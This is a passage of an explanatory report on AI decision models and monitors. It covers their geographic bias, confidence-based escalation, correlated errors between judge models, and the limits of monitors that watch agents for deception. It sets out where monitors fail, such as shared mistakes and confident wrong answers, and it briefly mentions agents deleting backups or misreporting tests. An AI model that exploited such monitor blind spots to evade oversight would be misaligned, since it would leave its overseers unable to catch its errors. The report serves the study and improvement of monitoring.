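A company could truthfully publish "89% recall", and readers would have no reason to suspect that the classifier misses 40% of harmful messages in that region, four times the rate elsewhere. Overall recall would fall only to 88.2% if the classifier caught none of the region's harmful messages, and would rise only to 90.2% if it caught all of them.

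Breaking down the same test by region may not help much, because a random sample of 1,000 harmful messages would contain only about 20 from the region. A recall of 0.60 measured on 20 messages has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, and reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 370 messages. Developers therefore have to collect extra examples from regions that make up a small share of their traffic.

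Weighting every country equally makes poor performance on one country more visible, but the average can still hide it. LlamaGuard-3 caught an average of 60% of harmful prompts about local subjects across the seven countries, but only 32% for Thailand. Measuring recall for a single country also requires enough harmful prompts. SEA-SafeguardBench has only eight harmful English prompts about taboos in Myanmar, so each one changes a classifier's recall on that set by 12.5 percentage points.

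## Decision models: labelling and escalating cases from different places

A decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each candidate label instead of writing text. Asked whether a post is a threat, it might return 0.93 for "yes" and 0.07 for "no". A safety classifier such as LionGuard 2 also returns scores, but only for the types of harm in its training data. A decision model accepts any question and any list of labels, so a platform can change its rules without training a new model.

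TypeSafe AI, a software company, introduced the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev can choose an option from a list, score something on a rubric, or estimate whether a statement is true. Willison (2026) recommends such models in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* for any task that amounts to classification, such as spotting spam. In October, Smith (2026) described a rival from Microsoft in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, and OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of another, which runs on its GPT-6 Luna model.

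The main attraction of decision models is their low price. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared Jev with 16 other judges, including GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and typically answered in 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. Over 4,850 judgments from public benchmarks, Jev was only 1.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. It was about as accurate when the answer was visible in the text, but 7 points less accurate on questions that needed expert knowledge and 28 points less accurate on logic puzzles.

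Some companies already use decision models as monitors. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an engineer at Datadog, a software company, who says the API helps score the risk of commands that AI agents write. Box, which stores documents for businesses, uses the API to sort documents and sends the less certain cases to human reviewers.

### Labelling photos from different places

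Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues published GeoDecisions, a test of whether decision models treat places differently, in *Seeing Is Locating* (November 2026). They ran it on Jev, GPT-6 Luna and four open models (pplx-decider, GLiDE, KnowLine and Sieve), as well as on Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, the general-purpose models on which the four open ones are based.

In the first task, the models labelled satellite images, photos of plants and animals, and 17,798 everyday photos with 100 possible labels. The four open models labelled 62.8–64.4% of the everyday photos correctly, compared with 50.1% for an older image classifier that had trained on photos from the same collection. The older classifier did far better on satellite images, labelling 69.8% correctly, compared with 35–43% for the open models.

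The researchers also measured whether each model's errors were close together on the map. Two models can each get 400 of 1,000 photos wrong, one with errors scattered around the world and the other with most of them in a few regions. For each of 2,000 points on the map, the researchers calculated how unlikely the model's pattern of right and wrong answers on photos within 100 km would be if errors fell at random.

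This score also rises when a model is wrong almost everywhere. To correct for that, the researchers shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among the photos, recalculated the score and subtracted the new score from the original. When the open models had to guess a photo's label from its coordinates alone, they were right less than 7% of the time. Their raw scores were 381 to 395, and their corrected scores were 9 to 23.

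On the everyday photos, the open models' corrected scores were 19.5 to 28.2, compared with 5.9 for the older classifier. Their errors were therefore three to five times as clustered, even though the models were more accurate. On a second measure, which compares the share of errors in 60 km squares with the share in the surrounding area, their errors were only 1.4 to 2 times as clustered. On one of the two sets of plant and animal photos, the decision models' errors were less clustered than the older classifier's.

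Wongso and colleagues suggest that uneven web text and images may explain the clustering on everyday photos. Another possible cause is that photos taken near each other often show the same thing. For example, one label is "alcatraz", and a model that kept choosing a different label for the former prison would produce a cluster of errors in San Francisco Bay. Most of the photos are from the United States and the study does not report accuracy by country, so the result does not show that the models did worse on photos from poorer countries.

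Qwen and Gemma had clustering scores of 15.4 and 17.1 before developers turned them into decision models. That further training raised the scores by between a quarter and three-quarters, so most of the clustering was already there.

Because a decision model returns probabilities, software can combine them with outside information about a place. Suppose a model gives a bird photo probabilities of 0.5 for species A and 0.4 for species B, but B is ten times as common at the photo's location. Multiplying each probability by how common the species is there puts B well ahead. Wongso and colleagues did this with a separate model that estimates which species live where. On the newer set of plant and animal photos, the open models' accuracy rose by 25 to 27 points, and their clustering scores fell from 34–54 to 6–7. The method did not help with everyday photos, whose subjects depend less on location.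 A content monitor could perhaps do the same with a table of how often a word is an insult in each country, but someone would have to compile the table.

### Rating the residents of 2,000 places

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues devised the second task for *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024). They chose 2,000 inhabited places around the world and asked five models of the time to rate each one from 0.0 to 9.9 on various topics. Some topics, such as infant mortality and temperature, have true values, but five others have none: the average intelligence, attractiveness, morality, likability and work ethic of residents. On these five, an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, give random ratings or refuse to answer.

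The models mostly gave low ratings to places in Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia, and high ratings to North America, Europe and Australia. As a control, the researchers also asked about things that don't depend on location, such as residents' body temperature. On these questions, the models' ratings had little in common.

Manvi and colleagues combined three quantities into a bias score:

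bias score = correlation × spread × (answer rate)²

The correlation measures how closely the places' ranking by rating matches their ranking by infant mortality, which stands in for poverty. The spread is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and the score includes it because large differences between places are worse than small ones. The answer rate is the share of questions the model did not refuse. Squaring it gives extra credit for refusals, so a model that answers half the questions has its score cut to a quarter.

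GeoDecisions uses the same places and the same score. When Jev rated intelligence in 500 of the places from their names alone, the correlation with infant mortality was −0.90, the spread was 0.70, and Jev answered every question. Its score was −0.90 × 0.70 × 1² = −0.63. The minus sign means Jev gave lower ratings to places where more infants die.

The table shows the scores for all 2,000 places when the prompt also included coordinates and nearby towns.

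| Model | Made from | Intelligence | Work ethic | Morality | Likability | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| pplx-decider | Qwen3.8 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| GLiDE | Qwen3.8 | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 4 | | −0.73 | −0.48 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| KnowLine | Gemma 4 | −0.84 | −0.79 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.33 |
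| Sieve | Gemma 4 | −0.68 | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Jev | not public | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

All six decision models rated residents of poorer places lower on all five topics. Wongso and colleagues conclude that the open models largely inherited this bias from their base models. The intelligence scores support this, since each decision model's score is close to its base model's. On attractiveness and morality, however, Gemma had almost no bias, while both models made from it had a clear one. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers had to read the base models' probabilities from lettered options.

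Newer models are not clearly less biased than older ones. KnowLine, Sieve and Jev all had worse bias scores for intelligence than Gemini Pro, the most biased model in the 2024 study, which scored −0.54 on the same scale. The comparison is loose because the 2024 scores appear to come from the ratings the models wrote rather than from probabilities.

### How a score near zero can hide a biased ranking

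GPT-6 Luna looks almost unbiased in the table, mainly because it rated nearly every place about 5.0 for intelligence, morality and attractiveness. On the 500 places where Jev scored −0.63 for intelligence, Luna's correlation was −0.62, its spread was 0.10 and its answer rate was 88%, which gives a score of −0.62 × 0.10 × 0.88², or about −0.05. Luna still tended to rate poorer places lower, but by very small amounts.

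Whether such small differences matter depends on how software uses the ratings. Suppose a model rates three towns, from richest to poorest, at 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9. A person would see almost no difference, but a program that sorted the towns by rating, or required extra checks for any town rated below 5.0, would treat the poorest one worst every time.

Luna's ranking was less stable than Jev's. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that 0.0 meant the highest intelligence, Luna's correlation for place names weakened to almost zero, while Jev's stayed at −0.87. With coordinates instead of names, reversing the scale raised Luna's refusal rate from 10% to 61%. The models in Hung's benchmark, by contrast, almost never refused.

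Manvi and colleagues had already found that a model's probabilities can show a bias that is hard to see in its written answers. GPT-4 Turbo's written ratings of morality had a correlation of 0.10 with infant survival. When the researchers instead averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, the correlation rose to 0.55. Decision models return such probabilities, so software that sorts cases by them can be affected by biases too small to appear in a written answer.

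### Prejudice more than ignorance

These ratings show prejudice more than ignorance, because the models had a good deal of information about the places. Given only place names, five of the six decision models ranked infant mortality with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.93 to the true values, while GPT-6 Luna reached 0.59. For all six, the correlation was at least 0.91 for temperature and between 0.69 and 0.87 for population density, night-time lighting and built-up area.

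A model can rate the residents of poor places lower only if it has some idea which places are poor. Teaching it more facts about Chad would therefore not remove the bias, and might make its ratings correlate more strongly with poverty. Ranking places is much easier than recalling exact figures about them, so these high correlations don't contradict the large errors in WorldBench and NaijaFacts.

The test is only indirect evidence about monitors. A platform would have no reason to ask a monitor how intelligent a town's residents are, and the open decision models had no way to decline the question. A more relevant experiment would give a decision model the same post many times, changing only the town it mentions, and check whether the probability of "threat" or "scam" rises for poorer towns.

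### Accepting confident labels and escalating the rest

The usual safeguard against a cheap model's mistakes is to accept its confident labels and escalate the others to a stronger model or a person. In the version Li and colleagues tested, Jev's confidence is the probability of its most likely label. The system accepts the label if this probability meets a threshold, such as 0.9. Otherwise it sends the case to GPT-6, whose answer replaces Jev's.

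With a threshold of 0.9, the system escalated 31.5% of the 1,610 held-out pairs of answers, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. It chose the better answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

The safeguard fails when a model is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues had Jev check 200 longer answers for false statements without any reference material. It was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence was no higher on the answers it judged correctly than on those it got wrong. The two other models in that test had the same problem. A monitor that must judge a rumour about a village council without any documents is in a similar position, so its confidence may be no better a warning than the inconsistent answers in WorldBench.

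Escalating to another model may not help much either, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts that Jev had also graded. On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the other models' verdicts matched its answer. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Even with the best possible thresholds, adding a second inexpensive language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

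Neither study compares countries. But nearly the same facts were rare in each of the web corpora that Kandpal and colleagues examined, so a second model may well lack the same local facts as the first. A reviewer who lives in the country is more likely to know them.

### Why abstaining can widen a gap

Escalation can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, and let them abstain when their confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on every dataset, but the group with the lowest accuracy benefited less than the others or became less accurate.

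On one dataset, the classifier labelled pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other. When it abstained on half of all cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On photos of celebrities, which the classifier labelled by hair colour, accuracy on the worst group fell as it abstained more. On the dataset closest to content moderation, which contains online comments to be labelled as toxic or not, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

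To explain this, the researchers place every case on a line. A case lies to the right of zero if the classifier's answer is correct and to the left if it is wrong, and its distance from zero is the classifier's confidence. Abstaining removes the cases nearest zero and leaves those at the two ends. If a group's cases lie mostly on the right, few of the remaining answers are wrong, but if they lie mostly on the left, most of them are.

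For symmetric distributions that meet a fairly mild condition, Jones and colleagues prove that abstaining always raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and always lowers it if it starts below. Suppose the cases in each group follow a bell curve, and the classifier abstains on everything within one standard deviation of zero. Accuracy then rises from 84% to about 96% in one group and falls from 40% to about 32% in another.

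The researchers grouped examples by their correct label and a misleading feature, such as whether a comment mentioned Christianity, rather than by country. They chose datasets in which classifiers were known to rely on such features. The same could happen with countries. For example, a monitor that has learned to treat messages about meetings as harmless would confidently pass the Ridge Brothers' invitation.

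The researchers addressed this by training the classifier to do as well as possible on its worst group instead of on average. The groups then had similar accuracy before the classifier abstained on any cases, and abstaining helped all of them. A monitor's developers could do the same with countries, but they would need to know which country each training example came from.

### One threshold for two countries

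In an invented example, a platform uses a decision model to label 1,000 posts from each of two countries as harmful or harmless. The model has good knowledge of country A, but it often misreads local names and slang in posts from country B, and does so with high confidence.

| Confidence | Posts from A | Wrong labels, A | Posts from B | Wrong labels, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 600 | 3 | 400 | 8 |
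| 0.90 to 0.99 | 250 | 14 | 450 | 122 |
| Below 0.90 | 150 | 53 | 150 | 50 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 70 | 1,000 | 180 |

Without escalation, 7% of the labels are wrong in A and 18% in B. The platform now sends every post labelled with a confidence below 0.90 to human reviewers. They receive 150 posts from each country, so they can't detect a problem from their workload. But those posts include 76% of the errors in A and only 28% of the errors in B. Of the labels the platform accepts without review, 2% are wrong in A (17 of 850) and 15% in B (130 of 850). Escalation has lowered the error rate in both countries, but the gap between them has grown from 11 to 13 points.

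If the platform raises the threshold to 0.99 for country B alone, it accepts only 400 labels there, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate among accepted labels is then 2% in both countries, and the number of wrong labels across both countries falls from 147 to 25, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. But 600 posts from B now go to reviewers instead of 150, and those reviewers have to know the country. If the platform can't find enough of them, people in B will wait longer for decisions. Using 0.99 for both countries would send reviewers 250 more posts from A and remove only 14 more errors.

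Separate thresholds work here because the model makes few errors on posts from B above the 0.99 threshold. If it had been wrong on 60 of those 400 posts, no threshold in the table would bring the error rate near 2%, and people would have to review nearly everything from B until someone improved the model.

### What labelled data the thresholds need

The platform can fill in such a table only if people who know each country label a sample of its posts. Li and colleagues recommend about 100 labelled items for each type of task. They also found that mixing tasks is risky. In one test, they used 64 labelled items from an easier benchmark and 32 from a harder one to set a threshold. The result, 0.7, worked well on the easier benchmark but lowered accuracy on the harder one by almost five points. Similarly, a worldwide sample in which most posts come from well-covered countries could produce a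 threshold that works poorly for less-covered ones.

A hundred labels may be too few if the platform wants to guarantee a low error rate. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the labels it accepts in country B are wrong, it would have to check 59 accepted labels and find no errors, or check 124 and find at most two. Even a threshold with a true error rate of 2% would fail the 124-label test about 45% of the time. With 300 labels, it would fail about 15% of the time. Because the platform knows the model's confidence in advance, it can save effort by having people check only posts above the threshold it is considering.

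As in the Ridge Brothers example, a low overall error rate can hide many misses. If 2% of posts in B are harmful, a random sample of 300 would include only about six harmful posts. The platform therefore needs extra examples of harmful posts, perhaps from user reports, and a separate limit on misses.

Li and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which the whole system is almost certainly at most two points less accurate than the stronger model alone. This saves the most money, but it treats the stronger model as the standard. If both models misread the same slang in B, accepting the cheap model's label doesn't count as a loss of accuracy, so the rule leads to a low threshold. In the study, it led to no escalation when the stronger model was no more accurate than Jev on the labelled items. For a country that both models know poorly, the platform should instead choose a threshold that limits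 the share of accepted labels that local reviewers find wrong.

For posts that don't reveal their country, the platform could use the strictest threshold, at the cost of more reviews.

None of these studies measured whether a decision model's confidence is less reliable in some countries than in others. Wongso and colleagues have released their models' predictions for the photo task. If the predictions include probabilities, other researchers could group the photos by country and check how often labels with a confidence above 0.9 were wrong in each country.

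## One model checking another model's statements about a country

A developer can try to catch an assistant's mistakes by having a second model read each answer before the user does. To correct a wrong statement about a country, the second model has to know something the assistant doesn't. The two models probably learned from much the same web text, so a fact missing from one may well be missing from the other.

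When two models both lack a fact, they may give different answers, which shows that at least one of them is wrong. But they may also give the same wrong answer, such as a fertility rate from an old survey that newspapers have quoted for years, and then the monitor has no disagreement to flag.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs. Pairs of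 accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers adjusted for company.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, grading the other models against its answers. This made models less accurate than the judge look better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also made more accurate models look worse than they were.

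Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had judges read and grade real answers. Nine open models graded the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers also asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave them each model's true accuracy and a measure of how similar any two models were:

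similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 75% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 58% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The study's version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

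Judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble each other because they give the same correct answers. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

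Both studies probably overstate how similar the best models' mistakes are, because some exam questions have a wrong official answer. Accurate models tend to agree with each other and disagree with the official answer on these questions, which counts as a shared error. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their counted errors. The results are also correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

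Two 2026 studies used newer models and looked at panels of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

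The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model correctly picked the better of two responses in 91–93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

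The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of all 11 judges was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. A low error correlation is therefore not enough reason to choose a small open model as the monitor. The small model could make many errors about a country that the assistant doesn't make, yet have almost no correct information that the assistant lacks.

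None of these four studies included questions about countries, and none shows that shared web text causes the shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible reasons why other judges repeated Jev's mistakes, including shared training, overly literal reading and unstated grading conventions, but their data could not distinguish between them. Web text is a more likely cause of shared errors about countries than of shared errors in essay grading, because experiments have linked repetition in the training text to factual recall.

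### Grading a question the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (2025) tested whether judges can grade responses to questions they can't answer themselves. The researchers wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and added questions from an existing benchmark after correcting its faulty reference answers. People labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. In one test, each judge saw one correct and one incorrect response and had to choose the correct one. The judge was given no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a person.

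The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own answer | Right: human answer | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer | Wrong: human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
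| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed with people much less on questions they could not answer themselves. Those questions may also be harder to grade, but GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.80 once it was given a human answer, so its drop came mostly from not knowing the answer. Writing its own answer first did not help on these questions, because that answer was wrong.

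Judges were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, especially when they had no reference answer or only one they had written themselves. A developer that uses the same model as assistant and monitor should therefore expect the monitor to miss more errors.

These models are now old, and their successors can answer most basic finance questions. But the strongest models in NaijaFacts got more than 70% of the Nigerian questions wrong. Claude Opus 5 could still grade the responses because Afolabi and colleagues gave it the official answers.

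Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put the same idea into a formula. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches it. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability *c*, the chance that it gets the question right, and a wrong answer with probability *m*, the chance that it makes the same mistake. Its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones is then

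½ × (1 + *c* − *m*)

where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A judge that makes the assistant's mistakes as often as it gets questions right is therefore useless, however often that is.

In the experiments, Claude Sonnet answered 57% of factual questions correctly. The formula predicted a grading ability of at most 0.78, and the measured value was 0.74. On research mathematics, where it answered 27% of questions correctly and guessing would have given 20%, it graded no better than chance. The result on one of the five tests exceeded the predicted limit, possibly because that measurement mixed the judge's skill with the difficulty of the questions.

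### What a reference answer can and cannot fix

Reference answers help most when a question has one right answer, as with an official statistic. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checked 500 pairs of answers for invented content. Its accuracy, averaged over good and bad answers, was 64.5% without help, 85.2% with the relevant background text and 91.9% with the reference answer. In another test, where many sentences were acceptable, a reference did not help and led the judge to flag correct sentences.

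The reference also has to be correct and complete. In *No Free Labels*, judges' agreement with people fell to 0.21 when they were given deliberately wrong references, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out something true. Judges that received retrieved facts did better on such cases.

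If a monitor's reference for Nigeria's fertility rate came from an earlier survey, the monitor would reject the current figure and accept the old one. Someone therefore has to keep the reference statistics up to date for every country the monitor covers.

### An illustration with 1,000 answers about Nigeria

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about Nigerian statistics and gets 280 right, the rate of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 in NaijaFacts. Suppose also that a monitor with no documents to consult has the same 28% accuracy. If the monitor's accuracy on each question is independent of the assistant's, it can correct 28% of the assistant's 720 errors, or about 202. If both models get the same questions right, the monitor can't correct any.

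The table repeats the calculation for a country where each model knows 75% of the facts, which is about what the strongest models scored on the UK and the US. The overlaps are invented.

| Each model knows | Overlap in knowledge | Assistant's errors | Errors the monitor can correct | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | Independent | 720 | 202 | 518 |
| 28% | Same facts | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| 75% | Independent | 250 | 188 | 62 |
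| 75% | Same facts | 250 | 0 | 250 |

If the monitor's knowledge is independent of the other model's, it corrects a similar number of errors about each country, but this removes 75% of the errors about the well-covered country and only 28% of those about Nigeria. Users would then get correct answers 94% of the time about the well-covered country and 48% of the time about Nigeria.

Two real models probably share more correct answers than they would if their knowledge were independent, but not all of them. If the knowledge of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were independent, they would share about 8 of their 28 correct answers, and a monitor could correct about 202 errors in 1,000 answers. But 11 of the 100 questions are about the statistical system and are much easier than the rest. If both models got all 11 right and their knowledge of the other 89 were independent, they would share about 14 correct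 answers, and a monitor could correct about 138 errors in 1,000 answers.

The overlap could be even larger, because 81 of the answers come from one survey report, and two models that could reproduce the same table from it would get many of the same questions right. Afolabi and colleagues have released each model's answer to each question, so other researchers could count the actual overlap.

### False alarms from an ignorant monitor

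The corrections in the table are a best case, in which the monitor knows which of its own answers are right. If it instead answers every question and flags the assistant whenever the two disagree, the number of flags also depends on how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

| Each model knows | Overlap in knowledge | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
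|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | Independent | Never | 720 of 720 | 202 of 280 |
| 28% | Independent | Half the time | 461 of 720 | 202 of 280 |
| 28% | Same facts | Never | 720 of 720 | 0 of 280 |
| 28% | Same facts | Half the time | 360 of 720 | 0 of 280 |
| 75% | Independent | Never | 250 of 250 | 188 of 750 |
| 75% | Independent | Half the time | 219 of 250 | 188 of 750 |
| 75% | Same facts | Never | 250 of 250 | 0 of 750 |
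| 75% | Same facts | Half the time | 125 of 250 | 0 of 750 |

In the first row, the monitor catches every error, but only because it flags 922 of the 1,000 answers, so it would save a human reviewer almost no work. If the developer instead let the monitor replace the assistant's answer with its own whenever the two answers differed, it would fix 202 errors but make 202 right answers wrong, and accuracy would stay at 28%.

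In the second row, the monitor flags 72% of the right answers and only 64% of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance. Chen and colleagues' formula gives the same result. The monitor answers 28% of the questions correctly and repeats 36% of the assistant's mistakes, so its grading ability is ½ × (1 + 0.28 − 0.36), or 0.46. For the well-covered country, the monitor also gives the same wrong answer as the assistant half the time when both are wrong, but its grading ability is 0.81.

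In the rows where both models have learned the same facts, the monitor can't correct any errors, but it also raises no false alarms, because it has learned every fact the other model gets right. If the models' guesses also differ on the facts they haven't learned, every disagreement marks an error. Such a monitor could still be useful for escalation if a person or a database can supply the right answer.

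It is an assumption that two models' wrong answers match half the time. Kim and colleagues' figures of 42% and 60% come from multiple-choice questions, and two models that each invent a mortality rate to one decimal place will match less often. They are more likely to match when both repeat an outdated figure or give one typical of the region. A monitor that accepts approximate matches would also count more pairs of wrong guesses as agreement.

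A monitor could avoid many of the false alarms by flagging only when it is confident, provided its confidence is a good indicator of whether it is right. Jev's confidence was not a good indicator when Jev had no documents to consult.

### Monitors that look for deception or broken rules

Geographic knowledge gaps arguably matter little for the monitors that AI safety researchers worry about most, which watch agents for deception, sabotage and broken rules. A deleted backup or a report of tests that never ran looks the same in every country, as do the dangerous commands that Claude Code's classifier blocks.

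Chen and colleagues support part of this reply. They limit their formula to questions with a single answer that a judge grades without outside evidence, and they say that checking is easier than answering when the judge has a rubric, evidence or a quick test. A monitor can use an agent's log as evidence and a written rule as a rubric. The poor results on Nigerian statistics are therefore very weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch a deleted backup.

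But monitors can share errors on tasks that require no local facts. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better response only 71% of the time on 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, and that their errors had a correlation of 0.60. People may disagree about many of those pairs, so some of the errors may again be defensible.

A monitor looking for deception may also need local knowledge. For example, an agent might tell its user that a Kenyan county doesn't require a licence for a food stall. If the log shows that the agent searched for the rule and found nothing clear, the monitor can tell that the agent was overconfident, but it needs to know the county's rules to tell whether the statement is false.

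### Invoices, permits and election claims

Local knowledge matters most when a monitor has to decide whether something is plausible. Suppose an agent pays bills for a company's office in Lagos and receives an invoice for diesel. The monitor can check the arithmetic and compare the bank details with the supplier's record without knowing anything about Nigeria. It needs local knowledge to judge whether the price per litre is normal, whether the tax is right and whether an office would buy that much fuel. A large diesel bill would be strange for an office in Chicago but is ordinary in Lagos, where many businesses run generators. A monitor that judged the bill by American norms might hold up the payment every month.

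The tax rate is easy to supply as a reference. A normal fuel price is harder to supply because it changes from week to week and may not be on any official site. The company's past invoices might be the best source, since they also show how much fuel the office usually buys.

Statements about permits depend on laws, which can differ between neighbouring towns. *Place Matters* (2025) proposes a way to compare how accurately models describe the law in different places, such as Los Angeles and London. A model summarises the law and cites the exact passage, then a person finds the passage and marks anything in the summary that the passage doesn't support. A monitor could do the same check if the local government has put its rules online.

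Having the text may not be enough if the monitor must also interpret it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test based on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another model's grades differed substantially from the examiners'. The study covers only this exam, so it can't show whether model judges do worse on Polish law than on American law.

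Plausibility can mislead a monitor that is checking an election claim. Suppose an assistant writes that a candidate won a Kenyan county with 61% of the vote. A monitor that knows only how the county usually votes would accept an invented figure close to the usual result and flag a correct report of an upset. Checking the official result takes seconds and would prevent both errors. Until officials publish that result, the monitor should abstain or escalate the claim to someone following the count.

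### The lack of measurements by country

No published study appears to have measured how well monitors of AI agents perform in different countries. The closest work studies models that judge written answers. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find the cultural errors that people have marked in long responses, across several cultural contexts. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an earlier finding that judges agree less with people on responses with culturally specific nuances. It recommends treating language proficiency and cultural knowledge as separate abilities.

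Khan and colleagues compared three judge models with human annotators in several languages. The judges had to decide whether a model had written a false story or refused to, which requires no knowledge of the country in the story. The judges agreed with the annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but noticeably less in Igbo. This drop comes from the language, so a monitor reading Igbo would have the same problem even if it had no gaps in its knowledge of Nigeria.

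To measure the knowledge effect, researchers could give an agent the same office tasks set in several countries, with all documents in English. Each country would have a set of ordinary invoices and permits and a matched set in which each document has a wrong tax rate, an abnormal price or a rule that doesn't exist. The researchers would report the monitor's misses and false alarms for each country, with and without access to official sources. They should also question the agent and the monitor separately about the underlying facts, to count the facts that only the monitor knows.

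Such a test needs people who know each country, and using another model as a judge would save only some of their work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. If measuring an assistant's accuracy on Nigerian statistics would take 1,000 labels from local experts, they would still need to provide at least 500 with the help of a judge that answers only 28% of the questions correctly.
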